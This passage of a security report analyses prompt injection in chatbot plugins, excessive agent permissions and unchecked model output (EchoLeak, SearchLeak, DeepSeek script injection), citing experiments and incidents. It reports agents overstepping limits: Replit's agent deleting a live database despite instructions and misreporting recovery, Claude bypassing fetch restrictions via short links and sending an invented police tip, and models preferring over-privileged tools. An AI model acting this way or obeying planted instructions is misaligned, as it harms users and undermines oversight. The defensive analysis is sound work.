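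The counts also do not measure actual damage. Severity ratings only partly correct for this, because they estimate what an attacker could do rather than what happened. The ratings also do not cover harm that involves no software flaw. The forty-dollar refund passed every check in the code, so there was nothing to patch, and it would not appear in the Fudan data, LiLCVE or GitHub's advisories.

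## What happens when untrusted text is given the wrong role

Public records contain few cases of role misassignment, but researchers can look for it directly in website chatbots. Thousands of sites use the same few plugins, and anyone can talk to the sites' chatbots.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues studied 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025). They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The sites included those of local governments, universities and international airports.

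A plugin maker does much the same job as an SDK maker. Its code connects the site to a commercial model, assembles the conversation and assigns the roles. The site's owner, who is often not a programmer, writes some instructions and may switch on a few tools. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites, 37 displayed a chatbot that did not work, in 13 cases because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot isn't working is unlikely to check which role it gives to customer reviews.

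### Two ways to misplace text

Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back without checking it. A visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier messages or add fake ones. Seven of the plugins accepted forged system messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. Storing the history on a server or digitally signing each genuine message would have prevented this.

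The other mistake is giving text from third parties the wrong role. Fifteen plugins could read the site's own pages to help the chatbot answer questions about them. They reduced each page to its visible text, without separating a product's description from its reviews. Seven plugins gave this text the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. Only one used the tool role. For most of the commercial plugins, Kaya and colleagues had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these classifications could be wrong.

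To find out how many shops this affected, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. They asked these shops' chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 of the 36 replied with details from the reviews. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. This plugin was also one of the seven that gave such text the system role.

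### What a forged role gained on live sites

Kaya and colleagues then tested the forged history on 300 sites that used the same plugin, trying to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the owner's standing instructions. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites. A forged system message worked on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one of the two worked on 219 sites (73%).

The leaks themselves did little harm. About three-quarters of the prompts closely followed templates that the plugin maker had published, and the owners' additions were mostly names, addresses and instructions about tone. The jump in success from 1% with a plain request to about 55% with forged messages is more worrying, because an attacker can use forged messages to request other things too. But the role may not explain the whole jump, since the plain request also used simpler wording. The researchers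 also had no real prompts to compare with the replies, and judged success by whether a reply read like a set of instructions.

### The same attack under different roles

For a more controlled test, Kaya and colleagues built a sales chatbot for a water bottle shop and ran it on 11 models. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the chatbot write computer code, which was unrelated to its job and would run up the owner's bill. In another, the chatbot had a tool to notify staff about certain topics in a chat channel, and the attacker tried to make it post a link of his choice in a company-wide channel.

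The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs when the chatbot had a hardened system prompt, which told it to refuse tasks unrelated to its job. Anthropic's and Google's models allowed only one system message, so the attacker could not add another.

| Models | Attacker's role | Forbidden task | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | System | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| | Assistant | 2.2 | 3.4 |
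| | User | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic (3) | Assistant | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| | User | 0 | 4.0 |
| Google Gemini (3) | Assistant | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| | User | 0 | 10.0 |

With the same hardened prompt, OpenAI's models did the forbidden task in 31 of 50 runs when the attacker's text had the system role and in none when it had the user role. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to a shift away from the examples used in instruction-hierarchy training, which assume correct role labels. A simpler explanation is that the models obeyed a system message that changed their task, as that training had taught them to do.

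The hardened prompt protected the Gemini models only when the plugin kept visitors in the user role. With a weaker prompt and the attacker in that role, the models wrote the code in an average of 3.7 of ten runs. The hardened prompt reduced this to zero, but when the attacker could forge an assistant message, the models still wrote the code in an average of 7.0 of ten runs. OpenAI's models refused every attempt from the user role even with the weaker prompt, so hardening could not improve their results there.

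For tool misuse, by contrast, correct roles gave the Gemini models no protection. They posted the attacker's link in every run in which he wrote as a user. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The hardened prompt helped little because it told the chatbot to stick to its job, which included notifying staff.

Kaya and colleagues repeated their experiments with explicit warnings added to the tools' instructions, which reduced attack success by 40% to 75%. The builder could do better by having the tool's code fix the channel, instead of letting the model choose it, and accept only topics the owner had listed. The attacker's call would then fail whichever model made it and whatever role the attacker had. Quarkslab's ownership check worked the same way.

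### One planted review in five places

Another of the experiments comes closest to the shop with the kettles. An innocent customer asks about a product, and the plugin retrieves a page with a planted review that tries to make the chatbot search for a rival brand and show her the results. Kaya and colleagues inserted the page into the conversation in five ways, with and without tags marking where it began and ended. These are the average successes in ten runs for OpenAI's five models, again with the hardened prompt:

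| Where the retrieved page went | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Separate system message | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| User message | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Tool message | 0.6 | 0 |

The tool role was safest with or without tags. The user role was the least safe, presumably because the models treated the review as part of the customer's request. Moving a review out of the system prompt is therefore not enough if the application then puts it in the customer's messages.

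Tagging untrusted text made a large difference when the text was in a separate system message, but almost none when it was in a user message. The first result gives some support to OpenAI's advice that builders may put untrusted text in any message if they mark it. But Anthropic's rule of keeping such text in tool results would have been safer, even with OpenAI's models.

Other models did not fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the planted review in eight of ten runs even with the strictest system prompt and the page in tags under the correct role. Claude 3.5 Haiku never obeyed the review, wherever the page was placed, but it had misused the notification tool every time an attacker asked it to as a user. A builder who chose Haiku for its resistance to planted reviews would therefore have been highly vulnerable to attacks by customers.

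Moving a planted review to a tool message made attacks on OpenAI's models succeed less often, as people who blame integration had predicted. Those who favor hardening the models had also correctly predicted that the benefit would depend on the model.

### Whether role still matters in newer models

The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and providers have since trained their models much harder against prompt injection. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents mostly refused harmful instructions that arrived as tool output, but carried them out when the surrounding software relabelled them as a user message. Better training can thus make correct labels more important, because a model that ignored roles would treat the text the same way under either label.

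Other tests in 2026 kept the roles correct and compared models. In one of them, *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer gave 32 model configurations instructions that conflicted with those of a higher authority. The models upheld the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average when a user's request conflicted with it, and resisted the conflicting instruction in 69.6% of cases when it was in a tool result.

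Models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in a tool result and GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2%, but the open model Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. These attacks did not adapt to the model, so a perfect score does not guarantee resistance to attacks that do. Anthropic's adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 when the model was controlling a computer.

McCauley and colleagues also varied how strongly the system prompt warned the model about tool results. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% with no warning to 88.9% with a detailed one, but Qwen's stayed at about 5%. A builder who wrote a detailed warning for Grok and then switched to Qwen would lose nearly all the benefit.

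On average, the models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 45.4% of attempts to make them misrepresent what a tool had returned. An attacker who plants a review might therefore find it easier to make the shop's agent misdescribe a kettle than hand over another customer's details.

### Position and style

In most of these experiments, changing a text's role also changes something else. For example, Kaya and colleagues put the attacker's instructions and request in one message when testing the user role, but split them between two messages when testing the other roles. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried to separate these effects. They gave 14 open models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as different ways of naming a field, and varied the role, order and written label while keeping the wording fixed.

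An operator's policy at the start of the system message, facing a later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note, won the following shares of the conflicts that the models decided:

| Models | Conflicts won by the policy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 63% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 76% |

OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to follow the instruction hierarchy, which probably explains much of their lead, though they also differ from Qwen in other ways. Qwen 3 usually followed the later instruction, whatever its role.

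Within a single message the order effect reversed, and models usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions. When both were in the system message, Qwen 3 followed the second only 24% to 36% of the time. A builder who used that model and pasted reviews below the refund policy in the system message might therefore be safer than one who correctly put them in a later tool message. This is an extrapolation, since Laddha and colleagues tested no attacks and no commercial models. Still, builders have good reason to test where they put a policy instead of trusting the system role to protect it.

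*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found similar differences among eight models. Some favoured the system message, some the user message, and for others the role made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why a correct label can fail. They trained a detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They then put text that sounded like a user into tool messages. In four open models, the detector still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so how the text sounded affected its assigned role more than its label did.

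Attacks succeeded more often when the agent misread the planted command as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. A reviewer who writes like a customer making a request might therefore gain some of a customer's authority, even if the builder has labelled the review correctly.

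Ye and colleagues also imitated the style of a model's own reasoning, and succeeded about 60% of the time against models that resisted ordinary attacks. He and colleagues found that newer models recognised and rejected this trick. That would probably not reassure Ye and colleagues, who argue that models resist attacks by memorising known patterns and remain open to new ones. But the success of relabelled text in newer agents is harder to explain on their account, because changing the label would have achieved little if only style mattered.

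### Disagreement over the right role

The right role for a text is not always clear. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular agents, most of them for programming. They planted a random marker in each source of text to see which role it had when it reached the model. Of the 282 sources they confirmed, 183 entered under the system role and only 30 under the tool role.

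Many of those 183 may deserve their authority, since the sources include the user's own settings. The case for project instruction files is less clear, because a programmer may have written them or downloaded them with a stranger's code. Codex and Claude Code give these files the user role, while Cline, OpenClaw and four other agents give them the system role. The same file therefore has more authority in Cline than in Codex.

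Pasting shop reviews into the system prompt is clearly a mistake, because no shop wants reviewers to instruct its agent. Project files, however, are supposed to instruct the agent, and agent makers have made different decisions about how much authority to give them. Whether these files belong in the system role is still an open design question, and an investigator who counted putting them there as a mistake would be taking a side.

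### How the makers responded

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and strengthened its prompt templates. This is a strong example of the value of safe defaults, because one maker's repair protected about 4,000 sites, roughly half of those affected, without requiring their owners to understand the problem.

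The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the flaw but said "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". It kept the design and made the plugin log a warning when someone forges a message. The other six plugins still had the flaw when Kaya and colleagues wrote. In April 2025, the seven unrepaired plugins were running on about 5,700 sites.

Kaya and colleagues had more trouble getting anyone to act on the risk from customer reviews. They told the makers of the two most popular plugins about it, and neither did anything to reduce it. Part of the difficulty is separating reviews from product descriptions on the same page, so the researchers wrote a program that finds the parts of a page where customers can post. On ten shops, it found the right areas with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. A plugin could leave those areas out or pass them to the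 model separately as tool messages. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that its defences might not withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

The makers of the coding agents have been more responsive. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings of Li and colleagues, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risks. Li and colleagues want every maker to publish a list of the sources its agent reads and the role it gives each one.

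Such a list would also help the owners of website chatbots. Two of the plugins in the Santa Barbara study each had more than ten CVEs for ordinary web flaws, yet no one noticed for nearly two years that the history was unchecked. Only two of the 15 plugins that could take in reviews showed the retrieved text in their dashboards, so most owners had no easy way to find a hostile review after it had misled a customer.

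## What happens when agents hold more permissions than they need

Even if the builder puts every review in a tool message, some models will follow a planted instruction, and the harm then depends on what the agent can do. Unneeded access can also cause harm without an attacker, because an agent may use it by mistake or to get around an obstacle.

### Three kinds of excess

An agent may have tools that its task does not require. For example, a builder who connects a shop's agent to an MCP server to look up orders might also give it the server's tool for deleting them. Even if every tool is necessary, the credentials can be too broad, for example when the look-up tool logs in with an account that can also change prices. An agent with the right tools and credentials may still be free to do too much without approval, such as paying refunds of any size. OWASP's "excessive agency", third on its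 2026 list, covers all three problems.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how someone who manipulates an agent can use the combined permissions of every tool it has loaded. It also describes how permissions accumulate over time, because developers request more for each new feature but give none up when they retire one.

### How common the excess is

Excess permissions are easiest to measure in databases, because a database credential permits a definite list of actions. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections holding 10,862 records of MCP servers and examined the code of 254 servers that connect to SQL databases. They sorted permissions into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. They compared the level each server's setup instructions requested with the level its code used.

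In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher permission level than the code needed. The instructions for 47 servers specified full control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and added records. One set of instructions recommended a superuser account for a server that reads three tables of metadata. Separately, 46 servers had database credentials written into their public code.

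The 81.5% is based on what server makers recommend, and a careful builder may have connected the same server with a narrower account. The comparison also leaves out queries that exist only at runtime, so a server that runs whatever query the model writes may need more access than its code shows. But the test can also miss excess access, because it has only three levels. The shop's look-up tool would pass even if it could read every customer's orders, because it only reads.

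*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered ten times as many applications. It scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications for sensitive functions and found network functions in 1,438, system functions (such as those that start other programs) in 1,237, and file functions in 613. These counts show how much power the applications have but not how much of it they need, since an application that fetches weather reports, for example, has to use the network.

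Builders cannot assume that a popular tool has modest powers. Among the 2,562 applications that Li and colleagues studied, 45% of those with ten or fewer GitHub stars used system functions, compared with 91% (43 of 47) of those with between 1,001 and 10,000 stars. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that little-known applications are riskier, because those with ten or fewer stars account for 1,837 of the "API calls" they counted. But their totals add up to 2,562, the number of applications, so they seem to have counted applications rather than calls. If so, the 1,837 figure shows only that most of the applications were little known.

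Excess permissions are harder to define for agent skills, because what a skill needs depends on the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that records periods of concentrated work. If a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history. Wu and colleagues call an action excessive if the request did not authorise it, or if the skill completes the task without it. By this test, 6,590 of the 68,312 skills they examined were over-privileged.

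*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. It classed 11.8% under privilege escalation, which combines excessive permissions, the use of administrator rights and the reading of stored passwords. The share with excessive permissions alone is unknown. A smaller sample of 1,218 contained 94 skills with excessive permissions, but that sample was deliberately chosen to include many rare flaws.

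Programmers had a habit of giving software more permissions than it needed before agents existed. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions where 1,896 would have been enough, often with a wildcard that grants every permission of a certain kind.

| Study | Sample | What counted as excess | Share |
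|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 254 database MCP servers | Requested permissions that the code does not use | 81.5% |
| *Permissions on the Loose* | 789 serverless applications | Granted permissions that the code does not need | 47.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 agent skills | Any sign of privilege escalation | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 68,312 agent skills | Actions that the user's task does not need | 9.6% |

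Much of the gap between the first and last rows comes from different definitions. Ma and colleagues counted permissions that a server requests but may never use. Wu and colleagues counted only excessive actions that a skill takes, so they would not count a skill that could read the whole disk but never did.

In ordinary software, an unneeded permission usually has no effect until someone breaks in, because no code uses it. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it can use an unneeded permission even when no one has broken in.

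### Two demonstrations and two losses

In July 2025, researchers at the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a developer's assistant connected to a database hosted by Supabase. They planted instructions in a customer's support ticket, and the developer then asked the assistant to show recent tickets. The assistant copied secret tokens from another table into the ticket, where the customer could read them. The assistant used a service key that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows, but the task needed only permission to read the ticket table. With that narrower permission, the assistant could not have read the tokens or written them into the ticket, even if the model had followed the planted instructions.

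Another demonstration concerned a platform rather than one builder's choices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that researchers had created a rogue agent on Google's AI platform with a single edit permission. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. Someone who maintains one agent doesn't need control over the others. If a platform's smallest permission allows that control, a builder who follows least privilege will still grant too much, and only the platform's maker can fully fix the problem.

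The best-known loss also occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. The agent needed to change code and try it on test data, but it had write access to the real data. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, so an agent that ignores an instruction to stop will damage only test data.

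*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, settings that programs share and that often include passwords. It leaked passwords for production systems and tokens for human resources. The review required only the code and one configuration file. If the assistant had run under an account without access to those passwords, it could not have leaked them.

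Narrower access would have prevented the losses from both Lemkin's agent and the code review. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented either, because nobody attacked Lemkin's agent and a missing file caused the code review to go wrong.

### When Claude worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, describes a larger set of cases without an attacker, covering four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports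 that Claude also sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact on the real world.

The model's conduct and its access both contributed to the invented police tip. A person doing research for an employer would know not to make one up, even if the website allowed it. But a tool that could read pages and not submit forms would have blocked the tip regardless of the model's judgement.

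The shortened links are harder to blame on careless permissions, because someone had already restricted the tool and Claude found a way around the restriction. A short link hides its destination, which is the same problem OpenAI described with lists of trusted sites. The restriction may have been badly designed, but a model that looks for gaps will find more of them than one that stops when it meets a limit.

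Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It chose to remove the access even though it can retrain Claude, which almost no builder can do.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than others it reported in July and September. In those, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

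The misconfiguration does not fully explain these incidents. Anthropic later edited a transcript from one of them so that it gave clearer signs of a real environment, but Claude Mythos 5 took offensive steps anyway. The company believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Models that choose the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use more power than a task requires, which cannot be learned from incidents. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks with no attacker. For each task, the model has six tools, any of which could complete it. Three have narrow permissions, such as a tool that reads a calendar, and three have broader ones, such as a tool that can also reach the user's email and files. The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated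 to permissions, such as a failed connection. A model fails if it uses a broad tool within five turns while it still has a narrow one left to try.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. The table shows six models from across the range. Its overall rates combine the paper's results for five types of risk, two of which have their own columns.

| Model | All tasks | Bypassing a safety check | Affecting more than the intended target |
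|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Many people would also use a stronger tool after two others had failed, so the strict definition may exaggerate the fault. Even so, an unreliable connection can lead an agent to use its most powerful tools.

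Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from using needlessly strong tools. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks in which it used needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice lowered that share from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B.

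These results support hardening in a broad sense, since some models overreach far less than others. They also support narrower permissions, because a builder could reduce every figure in the table to zero by leaving out the broad tools, which the tasks never require. With real tasks, however, a builder often cannot tell in advance which tools will be enough.

If an agent has to keep its strong tools, the builder or the SDK can at least label them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. The labels reduced the rate at which models chose stronger tools than they needed by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the labels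 mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until the narrow ones had failed.

Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. The best combination of model and prompt completed 51.1% of tasks without a strong tool, up from 18.8%. In nearly half the tasks, the agent still either failed or used a tool it should have avoided. An SDK maker could add such labels by default, but they cannot replace a credential that doesn't permit the dangerous action.

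### What narrower permissions would cost

Companies buy agents partly to avoid planning each step in advance, so they may object that narrow permissions take away what they paid for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say beforehand what an MCP application should be allowed to do, because it sits between a general-purpose agent and the computer, whereas a phone app usually has a well-defined purpose. Permissions are also hard to set in advance under Wu and colleagues' definition, because an action can be excessive for one request and necessary for the next.

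The objection hardly applies to permissions that no task uses. The 31 database servers that request full control but only read and add records would work as well with a narrower account. Ma and colleagues also built a check that runs outside the server and blocks any operation above the server's assigned permission level. In tests on 123 working servers, the check did not disrupt legitimate database use. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced throughput by 13.6%.

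Permissions that only some tasks use are harder to remove, but they can still be restricted with little loss of function. Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that excessive actions ran only when the user's request called for them. This prevented 88.6% of those actions, and every legitimate task in their test still worked. Access lists did worse in the earlier test on 24 tasks.

The shop's builder loses almost nothing by removing the agent's power to change prices or read other customers' orders. But the agent still needs to issue refunds, and a narrower credential can't separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones, so the refund tool has to make that check itself.

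Users also cannot express everything they mean through permissions. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to. When a user refuses permission for a step, an agent typically looks for another route to the same goal. This is helpful if the user only wanted to protect one sensitive file, but unwelcome if the user objected to the whole action. Claude's use of short links was a more serious case of the same behavior.

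### Approval requests that nobody reads

Where a builder cannot narrow a permission, the agent can ask a person before using it. This protects users only if they read the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example because it named a setup script without showing what the script would do.

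Neither source shows how often ordinary users approve requests without reading them, because one is a small study and the other started from reports of problems. But both attribute the behavior to requests that are frequent and uninformative, so adding more requests can make an agent less safe.

A skill can also remove confirmation requests without the user noticing. The standard format for skills has an optional list called "allowed-tools". *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that it lists tools the agent may run without asking, though a builder might mistake it for a restriction. In at least one major agent, the list switches off confirmation for those tools and leaves every other tool available. It gives the agent no new access, only more freedom to use the access it has, and everyone who installs the skill gets the same list.

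Developers using Claude Code can stop repeated permission requests by pressing a button labelled "Yes, and don't ask again" (TechSpot, *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys*, 2026). This saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project, often with any password the command contained. Some developers then published the file with their code. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 exposed credentials in 1,994 public repositories (The Hacker News, *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys*, 2026). Some were in the settings file, and others were in older versions of the code, shared settings and saved conversations (InfoQ, *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature*, 2026).

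InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that another firm, GitGuardian, counted 31,088 exposed secrets, 5,343 of which still worked when it found them. Both firms sell security tools and benefit from alarming numbers. Only about 1% of the 104,000 settings files that Apiiro found contained a real secret. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in the project by default. Anthropic's documentation advised developers not to publish the file, but Claude Code did not automatically exclude it from the repository. A safer default would have protected developers who never read that advice.

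There are better ways to reduce the number of permission requests. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%, though this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of "Always Allow" that applies only within a stated boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company, so users could stop the interruptions without giving the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests.

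*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with each request. Reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with few requests, an average of 0.75 per task. But requiring approval did not stop an attacker who split a payment into amounts too small to need it. This attack always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

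The shop's fifty-dollar cap has the same gap. A planted review of a popular kettle might trigger a forty-dollar refund for each customer who asks about the kettle, and no clerk would see any of these refunds. A daily limit on total refunds would contain the loss, and honest customers would wait for a clerk only on days when the agent had reached that limit.

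## What happens when model output is displayed or executed unchecked

Permissions and spending limits govern the tools an agent calls, but an agent without tools can still cause harm through its answers, because the browser that displays them also runs scripts and fetches images. Other applications use a model's text as a database query, a page template or a command.

These cases follow a pattern that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe. An outsider writes text that the model reads, and the application passes the model's response unchecked to a program that acts on it. The flaw is usually in that last step and is of a kind web programmers have known for years, but the model gives outsiders a new way to reach it. For example, one MCP server let coding assistants run commands on Amazon's cloud service and built each command from the model's text. Such servers often run on a developer's own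 computer, where a stranger cannot contact them directly. But a stranger could hide an instruction in a code file, and the assistant might then add a second command of the stranger's choosing.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to mislead the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a public chatbot that looked up order numbers from the conversation without checking whose they were. Anyone who typed a stranger's order number could get that customer's email and delivery address, and the numbers were easy to guess because they followed a pattern. The kettle shop's ownership check prevents this kind of leak.

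### Scripts in a chat window

In 2024 Johann Rehberger asked the model on DeepSeek's chat site for a list of strings that testers use to look for script injection. The page ran one of the strings as code instead of displaying it as text, as he describes in *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

So far Rehberger had attacked only himself. To attack someone else, an attacker has to get the victim's model to read hostile text. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, so Rehberger put an instruction in a text file. When a user uploaded the file, the model's answer contained a script, and the browser ran it with that user's access to the site. The script could read the token that identified the user to DeepSeek, and an attacker could take over the account with that token alone. In the demonstration, the script only displayed the token.

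The file contained the script in a disguised form, which the model turned back into working code. A filter on uploaded files could therefore have missed the script. The application has to encode the text when it puts it on the page, because the text is not in its final form until then.

DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging a few messages with Rehberger, which suggests that it changed the page rather than the model. A later entry in the vulnerability catalogue, GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), concerns scripts that DeepSeek's chat runs on a separate web domain. Some people dispute the entry because they think DeepSeek intended the scripts to run there. Browsers stop scripts on one domain from reading what another has stored, so a separate domain is a reasonable place to run code such as a small game that a user asked the model to write.

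The victim can be someone other than the person talking to the agent. If the shop's agent saves a summary of each complaint, and a clerk opens one on an internal page that doesn't encode it, any script in the summary will run with the clerk's access.

### Images that send data out

Images are a risk because the browser requests them without a click, and the URL it requests can contain data. If hostile text gets a model to write an image URL that ends in a customer's home address, the browser sends that address to the image's server as soon as it displays the answer. An application that removes only scripts doesn't prevent this, because no script runs.

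*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the best-known case. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Ravia's team at the security firm Aim sent an employee an email that covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions. When the employee asked such a question, Copilot read the email alongside confidential material and followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive item into an image address, without the employee having to click on anything.

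Microsoft had safeguards along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the email was worded as if its instructions were for the human reader. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed those written in a less common way. The page also restricted the browser to loading images from a list of approved sites. One of those sites, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on.

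Ravia says no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025 and finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In a blog post of the same name, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products".

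A year later, the security firm Varonis extracted data from Copilot's Enterprise Search in a similar way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that a link to Microsoft's own site could include a search term, which Copilot treated as an instruction from the user. Anyone who persuaded an employee to click such a link could therefore give Copilot instructions as that employee. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.

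Microsoft's page neutralised markup in answers only after Copilot had finished writing. Because answers appear piece by piece, the browser had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved sites, and Bing fetched the attacker's address. Bing had also been on the list Ravia published in 2025.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and called it critical, though it scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

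Training a model to distrust retrieved text might have helped against EchoLeak, because the instructions came in an outsider's email. It would have helped much less against SearchLeak, where the instructions arrived as the user's own request. Encoding the answer when the page displayed it would have stopped both attacks, because the browser would have shown the image's markup as ordinary characters. Varonis advises builders to clean output when the page renders it, not afterwards.

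Full encoding also removes the pictures that users want. A builder who keeps them can avoid relying on a list of approved sites, which failed in both attacks because a large company's sites have so many functions. In the shop, the model could output a product's name, and ordinary code could look up the address of its photograph. Customers would still see the photograph, but the model would never write an address.

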